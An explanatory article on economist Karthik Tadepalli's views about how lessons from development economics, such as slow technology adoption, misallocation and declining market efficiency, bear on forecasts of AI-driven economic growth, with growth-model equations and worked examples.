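# Karthik Tadepalli on lessons from development economics for forecasts of AI growth

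## Who is Karthik Tadepalli, and what has he said about AI and growth?

Karthik Tadepalli is an economist who works on development economics, the study of how poor countries become richer, and on how advanced AI will affect economic growth. He holds a PhD in economics from the University of California, Berkeley, and is a research scholar at GovAI, a non-profit that works on the governance of AI. He trained in development economics, and much of that field concerns places where incomes have stayed low even though productive technology has been available for decades. Forecasts of very fast growth from AI tend to start with improvements in AI and project how much richer the world will get as a result. Development economics bears on the step in between, which is how far and how fast a better technology turns into more production.

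### What economists mean by growth

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and its usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP). A country can raise output by putting more people to work, or by giving them more capital, meaning machines, buildings, vehicles and so on. It can also get more out of the same people and machines. Economists separate these sources with a production function, most often this one:

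$$Y = A \cdot K^{\alpha} \cdot L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. $A$ is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody thinks an economy literally multiplies its inputs together in this way. Economists like the form because it gives capital a constant share of costs, which for a long time matched the data. In growth rates it becomes a sum:

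$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L$$

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and $\alpha$ is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity, $A$. Nobody observes $A$ directly. It is calculated as a remainder, so it includes the effects of inventions, better management, a better division of work between firms, and measurement error. Tadepalli uses the same definition in *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay on why productivity growth in advanced economies began to slow fifty years ago.

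The United States is a frontier economy, meaning it already uses the most productive technology available. Over the long run, its productivity rises mainly when people invent something or find a better way to use what exists. A poorer country can also adopt machines and methods that richer countries already use, which leads to what economists call catch-up growth. Catch-up can be much faster than growth at the frontier because the inventions already exist, but it is far from automatic. Tadepalli once remarked, using the number figuratively, that poor countries today have a thousand times more knowledge than rich countries had a century ago, but have all kinds of trouble turning it into prosperity.

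Explosive growth is a much stronger idea than either of these. Writers on AI often reserve the term for growth in world output of 30% a year or more, about ten times the historical rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in roughly 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three. After a decade, an economy is about a third larger at 3% and almost fourteen times its original size at 30%. Even countries in rapid catch-up have not sustained growth close to 30%. There is a sizeable literature on whether AI could cause explosive growth, including the review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023).

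A forecast of AI capability covers which tasks AI systems will be able to do, and how well. For those capabilities to raise output, people have to put the systems to work, and the tasks that AI does not speed up have to stop holding back the rest. For example, if a drug takes two years to design and eight more to go through trials and approval, an AI system that designs it in an afternoon would be a major advance in capability but would shorten the whole process by only about a fifth.

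Growth economists call the slow steps weak links and take them very seriously. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to this difference in emphasis. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects on growth within decades or even years. The essay contrasts this with a recent paper in which the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Such estimates depend heavily on which links stay weak. If AI also shortens the trials, the calculation for the drug changes a lot.

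### Research on poor countries

Tadepalli's early interests were largely outside AI. He introduced himself on the Progress Forum, a website about technological and economic progress, as a second-year PhD student working on development, climate change and international trade. He wanted to work on growth and innovation but had no particular insights there yet. He wrote that progress mattered to him, but that his attachments made him "focus more on catch-up than expanding the frontier". He recommended *Technology and Underdevelopment*, by the economist Frances Stewart, because it gave a clear account of what technology is and what it means to improve a production process, and because it had challenged many of his assumptions.

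In 2023 Tadepalli began a series of posts for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. The series, *What we know about economic growth in LMICs*, covers the movement of workers between sectors, the growth of firms, and labour markets in low- and middle-income countries. Some effective altruists had argued that faster growth in a large poor country would do more good than any health charity. Tadepalli found the argument compelling but thought their picture of growth was too abstract to act on, because advice such as "lobby for general economic liberalization" gave nobody a specific intervention to evaluate.

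The opening post, *What do we really know about growth in LMICs?*, shows how he works. It starts from the observation that in every country that has become rich, workers moved out of farming, first into manufacturing and later into services. Tadepalli reports research that attributes half of this move to new generations who never start work on a farm, and about a fifth to education. Farm workers earn much less than other workers, but when researchers followed people who switched, they gained only 8% to 40% of the average wage gap. On this reading, most of the gap reflects differences in skill rather than barriers that keep workers on farms, so moving people without training them would achieve little. Tadepalli considers the point settled, but he also reports the objection that people who switch may be unrepresentative, which seems a good reason to be a bit less certain than he is.

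That post does not discuss AI, but one passage is relevant to it. Workers who leave farming today mostly go into services, which have been a poor way for countries to get rich because they are hard to export, hard to produce at scale and tend to employ educated people. Tadepalli writes that technology that eases each of these limits would be exceptionally valuable, including technology that lowers the skill needed for service work. An example would be software that let a nurse with little training make a reliable diagnosis. He considered the feasibility of such technology one of the defining questions of growth this century.

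Tadepalli's later work still concerns poor countries but adds technology policy. In *Want Growth?*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, he argued that development economists should focus on firms rather than on small targeted programmes or broad generalisations about growth. He then became a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, which supports writers on progress, and planned to blog about technology policy in developing countries. His questions included how important it is for a country to be technologically self-sufficient, how innovation systems in China or India differ from those in the West, and how a poor country should organise and fund its science. He saw a gap because development economists ignored technology policy and writers on progress focused overwhelmingly on rich countries.

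Tadepalli's subject at GovAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. His profile there says he wants to design economic evaluations for AI models, presumably tests that indicate a model's economic value as well as its score on an exam. He also wants to understand how AI will affect growth in developing countries, but the profile gives no forecast and lists no publications.

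### What he has said about AI

By September 2024 Tadepalli was explaining to effective altruists what different growth models imply for AI. The models that people in AI forecasting know best treat ideas as the source of growth. A tractor can work on only one farm at a time, but every factory can use the same improved tractor design at once. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast people come up with ideas. Tadepalli discussed a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which AI can automate both production and research. In that model, automating research can have dramatic effects, while automating production has modest ones.

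A simple formula shows why research is special. Suppose AI systems become good enough to replace human researchers. The effective number of researchers is then

$$L = H + \frac{A K}{c}$$

where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K$ is the computing power available to run AI systems, $c$ is the computing power that one artificial researcher needs, and $A$ now stands for the efficiency of the software. With 1,000 humans, a million units of computing power, an efficiency of 1 and a cost of 100 units, there are 10,000 artificial researchers alongside the 1,000 human ones. If they double the efficiency of the software, the same computers run 20,000. Research has produced more researchers, without anybody training a single new person. The formula assumes that an artificial researcher is a full replacement for a human one, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Both omissions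 flatter the result.

Tadepalli thought it plausible that AI would have large effects on research, and he accepted that in idea-based models this would have dramatic effects on growth. But he thought effective altruists overrated these models, which did not necessarily suit either AI or poor countries. He compared them with a model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, in which new technology has to take the form of machines. A new aeroplane design, for example, is of no use to passengers until someone builds the aeroplane. If AI came up with a thousand new technologies and nobody could manufacture them productively, growth would stay slow. Tadepalli therefore thought advanced robotics might do more for growth than a larger supply of ideas.

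He drew a related point from a model by Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum, in which firms compete by making better versions of existing products. In an economy like that, AI raises productivity only through what firms make and sell, so its effect on growth is smaller if workers resist AI tools or firms are slow to change. These conclusions are conditional on the models. In his view, a growth model is a way to tell a story in precise language and never proves that the story is true. He gave no growth rate or date.

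His clearest statement about AI itself came in a 2026 comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay by Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for a philanthropic funder. Matthews (2026) admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss worries about AI in 2015. A commenter replied that the AI safety movement might not have changed anything. Tadepalli answered that just granting that the movement had been right about the trajectory of AI was "a huge update". He had thought AI was "a nothingburger", and had found a well-known report's forecast of human-level AI by 2047, based on comparisons with biological brains, "ludicrously optimistic". He now thought he had been wrong and the AI safety community had been right about AI progress, or even too pessimistic. He added that whether the community had done much to reduce the risks was a different debate.

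He does not say in the comment when he changed his mind. He was already taking large effects on research seriously in 2024, so the change may not have been sudden.

The Roots of Progress Institute lists two Substack essays by Tadepalli about AI: "R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration" and "How could we ban recursive self-improvement?" Anthropic makes the Claude models, and R&D compute is the computing power used for research and development. None of the five listed titles is about AI in poor countries. The titles alone do not show what he argues in the two AI essays or how he expects AI to affect GDP.

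Recursive self-improvement always involves feedback in which more capable AI helps to make AI more capable, but people use the term for different things. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, some people apply it to any such feedback. Others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that runs without humans. Tadepalli has written in a forum comment that the process relies on an improved AI being able to design future AIs. The researchers at METR prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They list ways the acceleration could fade, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a self-sustaining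 acceleration in AI capability inside AI companies would leave open how quickly hospitals, farms and factories produce more.

Tadepalli was sceptical about AI capability, but says he no longer is. Doubt about AI's effect on economic output is a separate matter. Matthews, for example, now trusts the people who predicted rapid AI progress much more than he did, but he still views predictions of 30% annual growth with "extreme skepticism", though he no longer dismisses them outright. Tadepalli endorsed what Matthews said about the trajectory of AI, but his comment does not mention growth, so it does not show that he shares Matthews's doubts about it.

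Tadepalli's only recorded views on output are his 2024 reservations about manufacturing and firms. These are compatible with very capable AI, but their strength depends partly on how capable AI becomes. Robots that build other robots would loosen the limit on manufacturing, so someone who has concluded that AI is moving faster than expected has some reason to think this limit will ease sooner too. Better AI is less likely to overcome slow change inside firms, since a firm can leave an excellent tool unused. It is unclear from the 2026 comment whether faster AI progress has changed Tadepalli's mind about either reservation.

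## Why might new inventions fail to raise output?

An invention raises output only once somebody produces it and other people buy and use it. In *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (Asterisk, issue 12, late 2025), Tadepalli argues that researchers still produce valuable inventions at about the old rate, but that markets have become worse at turning them into output. He is disputing the most popular explanation for slow productivity growth in rich countries, which is that good ideas have become scarcer.

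### Why ideas can sustain growth

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Adding machines cannot explain this on its own, because each extra machine adds less output than the last when the number of workers stays the same. A country that relied on machines alone would have to invest a larger share of its output every year to keep growing at the same rate, and would eventually have to invest more than it produced.

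Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for the explanation of growth that most growth economists now use. Tadepalli illustrates it with a factory that makes 100 cars a day. Building an exact copy of the factory should bring the total to 200. The owner has to pay for a second set of workers and machines, but both factories can use the same car design and the same idea of an assembly line. Doubling the workers and machines while also improving the design would therefore more than double output.

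Romer's model has a simple rule for how ideas accumulate:

$$\dot{A} = \delta H A$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot{A}$ is the number of new ideas per year, $H$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $\delta H$, so a fixed number of researchers keeps the stock of ideas growing at a constant rate forever. Doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate.

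### The case that ideas are getting harder to find

In practice, more researchers have not brought faster growth. US research effort has risen by a factor of 20 since the 1930s, yet productivity growth is slower than it was. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the gap with an equation that comes from Romer's model:

$$\text{productivity growth} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

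"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for decades, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major US crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort devoted to them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

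Growth economists capture this with a small change to Romer's rule:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta H A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, this is Romer's model again. If it is positive, each percentage point of growth takes more researchers as the stock of ideas gets larger. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an essay on the Progress Forum, puts the $\beta$ that Bloom and colleagues need for the US economy at about 3. At that value, doubling the stock of ideas makes each researcher one eighth as productive.

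### Seeds that farmers do not buy

Tadepalli accepts these numbers but does not accept that they measure the productivity of research. Suppose plant breeders develop better seeds, but farmers do not buy them because they have not heard of them or do not want to risk a harvest on something new. Yields stagnate, so research appears to have failed when judged by the equation, even though the breeders have succeeded. If a seed raises yields by 20% but only a tenth of farms plant it, the average yield rises by only 2%, and the breeders look a tenth as productive as they are.

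Growth per researcher is really the product of two things:

$$\frac{\text{growth}}{\text{researchers}} = \frac{\text{ideas}}{\text{researchers}} \times \frac{\text{growth}}{\text{ideas}}$$

Bloom and colleagues observe only the left-hand side of the equation. They attribute its whole decline to the first term on the right, while Tadepalli thinks much of it comes from the second.

This objection is stronger for crops than for chips. The density of a new chip does not depend on how many customers buy it or which manufacturer is largest. Weak demand might stop a manufacturer from producing a design, but it is hard to see how slow adoption could explain an 18-fold rise in effort for the same rate of improvement. Tadepalli calls Moore's law perhaps the most compelling evidence on the other side, and the seed example does little to weaken that evidence.

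### What patents show

For a more direct measure of ideas, Tadepalli turns to the April 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, who linked US patents to Census Bureau records of firms. Tadepalli reports in Asterisk that the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending was 50% higher than in 1977. The ratio varied too much for the economists to be confident that it had risen, but it had clearly not collapsed the way falling research productivity would suggest.

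More patents would mean little if they covered smaller advances, so Fort and her co-authors also counted breakthrough patents. The text of these patents differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. Patents for the telephone and the typewriter score highly on this measure. Tadepalli reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977.

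That last result looks weaker in the May 2026 revision. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) still find that patents per R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Breakthroughs per R&D dollar surged around the personal computer and internet boom and then fell back, though they ended above where they started. The economists also followed individual firms over time and found that when a firm spent 10% more on R&D, it obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s.

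They ran 18 tests of whether firms were patenting less over time for the same research inputs, and found a statistically significant decline in only two. One of the two compares patent grants with R&D spending, which is about the most direct comparison available, so it probably deserves more weight than a simple count would give it.

Patents also miss many inventions. Firms keep some secret, and patent offices change what they are willing to protect. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. The mix of patents has also changed, with manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents falling from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s. A software patent and a machine tool patent may not count equally as ideas.

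Defenders of Bloom and colleagues make a more basic reply, that patents per researcher and growth per researcher are different measures. Suppose ten researchers add 50 patents in a year to a stock of 1,000, so the stock grows by 5%. Decades later, ten researchers add 75 patents in a year to a stock of 5,000, so it grows by 1.5%. Patents per researcher have risen by half while growth per researcher has fallen by 70%, so both sides could be reporting their own number correctly.

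Exponential growth depends on the second number, which is what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short defence on the Progress Forum, uses the phrase in the same sense. It adds that people also get better at finding ideas, so growth depends on the balance between the two. According to the post, this balance explains only part of the slowdown since the 1970s.

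Fort and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that their firm-level results predict a larger flow of patents but do not guarantee a higher growth rate. They also find that the growth rate of the total stock of US patents has increased, which counts against a steady decline. But R&D spending roughly tripled over the period, so growth per R&D dollar still fell unless the growth rate of the stock also tripled. The patent evidence rules out the extreme claim that each researcher produces fewer inventions every decade, but not a milder version of it.

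### When better firms lose market share

Tadepalli's alternative explanation is a decline in allocative efficiency, the degree to which labour, capital and market share go to the more productive firms. Average productivity in an economy depends on how productive each firm is and on how much of the market each firm has:

$$\bar{A} = \sum_i s_i A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the productivity of firm $i$ and $s_i$ is its share of the market. Take two firms with productivities of 200 and 100, each with half of the market. The average is 150. Now both firms improve by 10%, to 220 and 110. If the shares stay the same, the average also rises by 10%, to 165. If the better firm's share drops to 40%, the average is only 154, a gain of less than 3%. Each firm has done just as well as before, but most of the improvement has disappeared from the total.

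Something like this appears to have happened in the United States. Tadepalli cites a 2017 Federal Reserve paper by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity had grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones. Economists have looked for a similar loss, known as misallocation, in India and China.

Shifts in market share toward less productive firms can offset only so much growth. In the example, the average cannot fall below 110 even if the weaker firm takes the whole market. A single shift lowers the level of productivity once. Growth can stay low for decades only if market share keeps moving toward less productive firms, or if the earlier fast growth relied on it moving toward more productive ones.

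Tadepalli also uses a 2020 study by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who built a model to find out why American business had become less dynamic, with more concentrated markets, higher markups and fewer productive new firms. They compared several causes, including corporate taxes, R&D subsidies and the cost of entering a market, and attributed almost all of the decline to lagging firms becoming less likely to catch up with the leader in their industry. Akcigit and Ates interpret this as knowledge spreading more slowly from leaders to laggards. Tadepalli thinks that goes too far, because firms can also catch up for other reasons.

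His own interpretation also has a problem. He concludes that less productive firms remain market leaders while more productive firms cannot catch up. In the model, however, a lagging firm is less productive than the leader. If it fails to catch up, it stays unproductive, which holds down average productivity without any change in market share. Decker and colleagues describe something different, customers and workers moving towards weaker firms. Both could be true, but the failure of weaker firms to improve, which Akcigit and Ates describe, does not explain why customers and workers would move to them.

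### Are markets rewarding inventions less?

One result in the 2025 version of the patent study supports Tadepalli more directly. Economists estimate what a listed company's patent is worth from how the company's share price moves when the patent office grants it. According to Asterisk, the average patent has become less valuable by this measure, even though firms produce more breakthroughs per dollar. Tadepalli concludes that firms make better technology but get smaller rewards. A simpler possibility is that the average patent now covers a less useful invention.

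The revised study gives mixed evidence on whether innovative firms still benefit from their inventions. Fort and colleagues find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth became stronger, whereas it should have weakened if markets had stopped rewarding invention. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points more also tended to see sales per worker grow 1.2 points more. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. However, firms with patents outgrew other firms from 1987 to 2002, then lost this advantage and grew more slowly than the others in the 2010s. The economists attribute the later weakness to factors that affected patenting firms in general, whether or not a firm was inventing more.

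Nobody has established what those factors are. Tadepalli suggests that large firms may use their market power to keep competitors small, that regulation may protect them, or that investors may have become worse at finding promising firms. He says he does not know which is right. Fort and colleagues add that firms may now learn less from each other's inventions. They note that companies with more than 10,000 workers have regained their share of breakthroughs, about 70%, which could mean that they are better at excluding rivals.

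Recent data do not settle the question either. US productivity growth has picked up, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). A theory of declining markets would have to explain this recovery as well as the slowdown.

### What this would imply for AI forecasts

The Asterisk essay is about the United States and does not mention AI, but it bears on a common kind of forecast, in which AI speeds up growth by doing research. For example, the economist Anton Korinek warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, as Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Epoch AI disagrees with the wider view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating R&D, but describes it in *Most AI value will come from broad automation,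 not from R&D* as popular among influential people in the industry.

Suppose AI multiplies the effective number of researchers by 1,000. Growth in ideas jumps, then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old pace once $A^{\beta}$ is 1,000 times larger than it would otherwise have been. The stock of ideas, $A$, is then 10 times larger if $\beta$ is 3, but 1,000 times larger if $\beta$ is 1. If Tadepalli is right, forecasters should therefore expect much more invention from automated research.

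Let productivity be $A^{\sigma}$, where $A$ is the stock of ideas and $\sigma$ measures how well the economy turns ideas into output. If $\sigma = 1$, ten times as many ideas make the economy ten times as productive. If $\sigma$ is lower, the same increase in ideas raises productivity less.

| Assumption | $\beta$ | $\sigma$ | Eventual gain in ideas | Eventual gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
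| Ideas are hard to find, markets work well | 3 | 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Ideas are easier to find, markets work badly | 1 | 1/3 | 1,000-fold | 10-fold |
| Ideas are easier to find, markets work well | 1 | 1 | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

The numbers are only illustrative, and they concern the eventual level of productivity, not how soon it arrives. The first two rows give the same answer because past growth in output and researchers reveals only the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\beta$. The Progress Forum critique likewise objects that infinitely many combinations of parameters fit Bloom and colleagues' data. In a follow-up, *Against the burden of knowledge*, the same critic concedes having shown only that "Something Is Getting Harder And We Aren't Sure What".

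If markets stay as they are, Tadepalli's argument changes the explanation more than the forecast. Automated research would produce far more inventions, but most of their potential would go to waste. The forecast changes a lot if markets improve, as in the third row. AI might improve markets by helping weaker firms copy better ones, or worsen them by strengthening dominant firms, but the essay gives no reason to expect either outcome.

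A constant $\sigma$ is also a simplification, because Tadepalli thinks markets have become worse over time. If the cause is that better firms have lost market share, the damage is limited. In the two-firm example, if AI made both firms ten times as productive, their productivities would be 2,000 and 1,000. Even if the less productive firm took the whole market, the average would be 1,000, more than six times the original 150. Shifts in market share could therefore offset much of the gain, but not all of it. The whole gain could be lost if firms never adopted AI, since the less productive firm would then stay at 100.

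## What does the experience of poor countries show about adopting new technology?

Firms in poor countries often do without technology that firms elsewhere have used profitably for decades. Sometimes the technology has not arrived yet, but more often it has arrived and few people use it. Economists use the term "adoption lag" for the number of years between a technology's use in frontier economies and its use in a given country. "Intensity of use" is how widely and heavily the country uses the technology after that.

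### Late arrival and light use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over the last two centuries. They separately estimated the effects of how late a technology arrived in a country and how much people used it. On a graph of a country's use of a technology over time, later arrival shifts the curve to the right, and lower use shifts it down. They found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries have become more alike, while the gap in intensity of use has widened.

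That gap has a large effect on income. Suppose a machine makes each worker who uses it 50% more productive, and it arrives in a rich country and a poor one on the same day. If 80% of workers use it in the rich country but only 20% do in the poor one, average productivity rises by 40% in the rich country and 10% in the poor one.

The late arrival of technology in poor countries explains a significant part of the divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries during the nineteenth century, and poor countries' lighter use of technology explains the divergence during the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri used a model to calculate that the two patterns together account for 80% of the divergence since 1820. That figure doesn't explain why people in poor countries use so little of the technology they have.

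### Productive firms that stay small

One possible reason is misallocation, meaning that less productive firms keep workers and capital that more productive firms could use. Tadepalli blames a similar problem for slow growth in the United States, but it appears to be much larger in poor countries.

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, measured misallocation using records of individual manufacturing plants. In an efficient economy, an extra worker should add about the same value at every plant in an industry, because plants where the worker would add more can offer higher wages. If an extra worker adds $10,000 a year at one plant and $4,000 at another, moving one person from the second to the first raises output by $6,000 without any new technology. Hsieh and Klenow found larger differences between plants in China and India than in the United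 States. They calculated that reducing them to the American level would raise total factor productivity in manufacturing by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

Klenow (2022) compares these gains with the whole productivity gap. American manufacturing was 2.3 times as productive as Chinese manufacturing in 1998. Misallocation accounted for a factor of 1.5, and everything else for another factor of about 1.5. In 1994, American manufacturing was 2.6 times as productive as Indian manufacturing, and misallocation accounted for a factor of 1.4. On these figures, misallocation may explain about half of China's gap and a third of India's.

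Removing all misallocation, including the part that also exists in the United States, would have a larger effect. In slides on the same research, Hsieh and Klenow say that productivity could double. Discussing the research in 2024, Tadepalli put the gain at two to three times. He pointed out that even this is small compared with the income gaps between these countries and the United States, which he put at 6 to 30 times. He also warned that the method may exaggerate misallocation. For example, a plant that misreports its machinery can look as if it has far too much or too little capital.

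Tadepalli's favourite evidence is about how firms grow. In *Want Growth?*, he reports that an American company that survives for ten years has on average tripled its workforce, while an Indian one that survives for twenty has added only 20%. He thinks the biggest obstacle may be that firms can reach so few customers. People buy from whoever is nearby, so good firms gain little from getting better and pose little threat to bad ones.

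His example of how this can change comes from the Indian state of Kerala. Fishermen there used to buy their boats from the builder in their own village, whether or not the boats were any good. Mobile phones let them compare fish prices elsewhere, so they began selling their catch in other villages, where they met other boatbuilders. Within six years the number of builders had fallen by 60%, and the remaining builders had taken over the work. Phones made boatbuilding more productive without improving any builder's skills. AI that helps customers compare sellers could have a similar effect, even if the sellers never use it.

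### Why profitable methods go unused

Better access to customers gives firms a reason to improve, but firms also need to know how. In a review of research on firms in developing countries, Verhoogen (2022) treats know-how as a separate influence from the markets where firms sell products and buy inputs.

Tadepalli's main evidence on management is a randomised trial that Nicholas Bloom and co-authors published in 2013. It tested the importance of know-how in large Indian textile firms. Some plants received five months of free help from an international consultancy, while a comparison group received only a one-month diagnosis of their problems. Productivity in the first group rose by 17% within a year, and the extra profit was more than the consultants' normal fee. The methods were no secret and most of the firms had been in business for over twenty years, but managers had not heard of many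 of the methods and doubted the rest.

AI can now give a factory manager this kind of information for almost nothing, which is reason for optimism if ignorance was the main problem. Deena Mousa, who writes about global development, is less hopeful. In a 2026 essay on why AI may benefit poor countries less than rich ones, Mousa argues that people learn good management by doing it, and that a firm may get excellent advice and still be unable to reorganise its work. The trial gives this argument some support, since plants that received only the diagnosis adopted far fewer of the methods.

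Tadepalli draws a similar lesson from Chinese factories that received steelmaking machines from the Soviet Union. Productivity rose in the factories that received only machines, but their advantage disappeared within 20 years as the machines wore out. The advantage lasted for decades in factories where Soviet engineers also trained the workers.

Even a firm that understands a new method may not use it if its workers lose out. David Atkin and co-authors, including Verhoogen, invented a cutting tool that wasted less artificial leather and gave it to randomly chosen football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all the firms stood to save money, but 15 months later few were using the tool. Firms typically paid their cutters by the piece. The tool slowed the cutters down at first, and they gained nothing from saving leather, so some misled the owners about how useful it was.

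The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer at each firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they had mastered the tool. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was small compared with what a firm could save, so removing the obstacle cost little once someone had understood it. *Want Growth?* does not mention this experiment, but Tadepalli's 2024 remark that workers might resist AI tools concerns the same problem, since a clerk whose job is paperwork has little reason to show an employer how much of it AI can do.

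### Institutions and unsuitable technology

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, put many of these obstacles into one model. Every country in it eventually grows as fast as the frontier, because a country that falls further behind has more to copy. The obstacles determine how far behind it stays. In the long run, the country's technology as a fraction of the frontier's is

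$$q^* = \left(\frac{\theta \, \beta \, \pi}{\Gamma \, (\rho + g)}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

On the top line, $\theta$ is absorptive capacity, or how well firms can use foreign technology, which depends on things like education and management. $\pi$ is the profit from a new product, and $\beta$ is the chance that a firm keeps this profit instead of losing it to corruption or expropriation. On the bottom line, $\Gamma$ is the cost of adopting a technology, $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, and $g$ is the growth rate of the frontier. The exponent $\varepsilon$ measures how much easier copying becomes for countries that are further behind.

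With Acemoglu and his co-authors' illustrative numbers, the country ends up with about 55% of the frontier's productivity. If corruption took half of firms' expected profits, the country would end up with about 29%. Poor infrastructure raises $\Gamma$, for example when a firm has to buy a generator before it can run a new machine.

Faster growth at the frontier also leaves the country further behind. If $g$ rises from 1.5% to 4.5% a year and nothing else changes, the country eventually grows at 4.5% too, but stays at about 27% of the frontier's level. A model from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, uses a fixed delay in adoption and also predicts a growing income gap.

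The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out trade and machines, and $\beta$ represents a huge variety of institutions. It is more useful for showing how obstacles combine than for predicting any particular country's income.

Technology may also be a bad fit for the country. Inventors mostly work for customers in rich countries, so they design for the skills, climates and diseases found there. Frances Stewart, whose book Tadepalli recommended, helped to develop this idea, known as inappropriate technology. For example, a seed bred to resist an American pest is less useful where farmers face a different one. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry, whose study Acemoglu and colleagues cite, used data on seeds and on crop pests and diseases in different places. They found that such mismatches can explain up to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

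Acemoglu and colleagues warn that AI could widen income gaps in the same way if developers design it mainly for advanced economies. Mousa gives examples from medicine. An AI system for detecting tuberculosis flagged only about 25% of abnormal X-rays in a South African study, although it had passed tests elsewhere. The developers of a skin-disease app reported roughly 70% accuracy on images of mostly light skin. When researchers tried it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis only 17% of the time. Developers could fix much of this by collecting better data, and newer general-purpose models may already do better. But somebody has to pay for the data, and Mousa reports that more than half of the doctors in a 2024 survey in Bangladesh still kept records on paper.

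### How much do people in poor countries use AI?

Microsoft has the broadest data on AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives earlier estimates from this series, with the United Arab Emirates first at 59.4%, the United States at 26.3% and China at 15.4%. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) covers 147 economies and shows that people in richer countries generally use AI more. Use among people in poorer countries who already have internet access suggests that many others would use AI if they could get online.

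Data from Anthropic show an even larger gap. According to Mousa, Singapore's share of Claude use is 4.6 times its share of world population, while India's is 0.27 times. The average person in Singapore therefore uses Claude about 17 times as much as the average person in India.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is more optimistic about how fast AI is spreading. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet took 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This is impressive, but the comparison is a bit generous because middle-income countries have about three quarters of the world's people and the figure excludes the poorest countries. It also mainly shows that the adoption lag has become very short, as one would expect from Comin and Mestieri's research.

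People who open a chatbot also don't necessarily produce more with it. Microsoft's figures are modelled estimates that count anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). A student who asks one question counts as much as an accountant who works with AI all day. The ranking therefore doesn't show that AI contributes more to production in the Emirates than in the United States.

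VoxDev's *The development economics of AI* (2026), a summary of a podcast series that Mousa co-hosted, gives the example of a lawyer who starts drafting documents with AI. The lawyer might take on more clients or might work less hard, and the usage data would look the same either way. An organisation called Adalat AI makes transcription tools to help judges in India get through a backlog of fifty million cases. When it introduced the tools, some judges didn't know how to update their web browser.

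A few economists have looked directly for effects on production. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) uses growth figures for 16 industries in 56 economies. It combines a measure of how useful AI could be in each industry, which is high in finance and low in farming, with an index of how prepared each country is to use AI. If AI raises growth, industries like finance should outgrow industries like farming by a wider margin in well-prepared countries.

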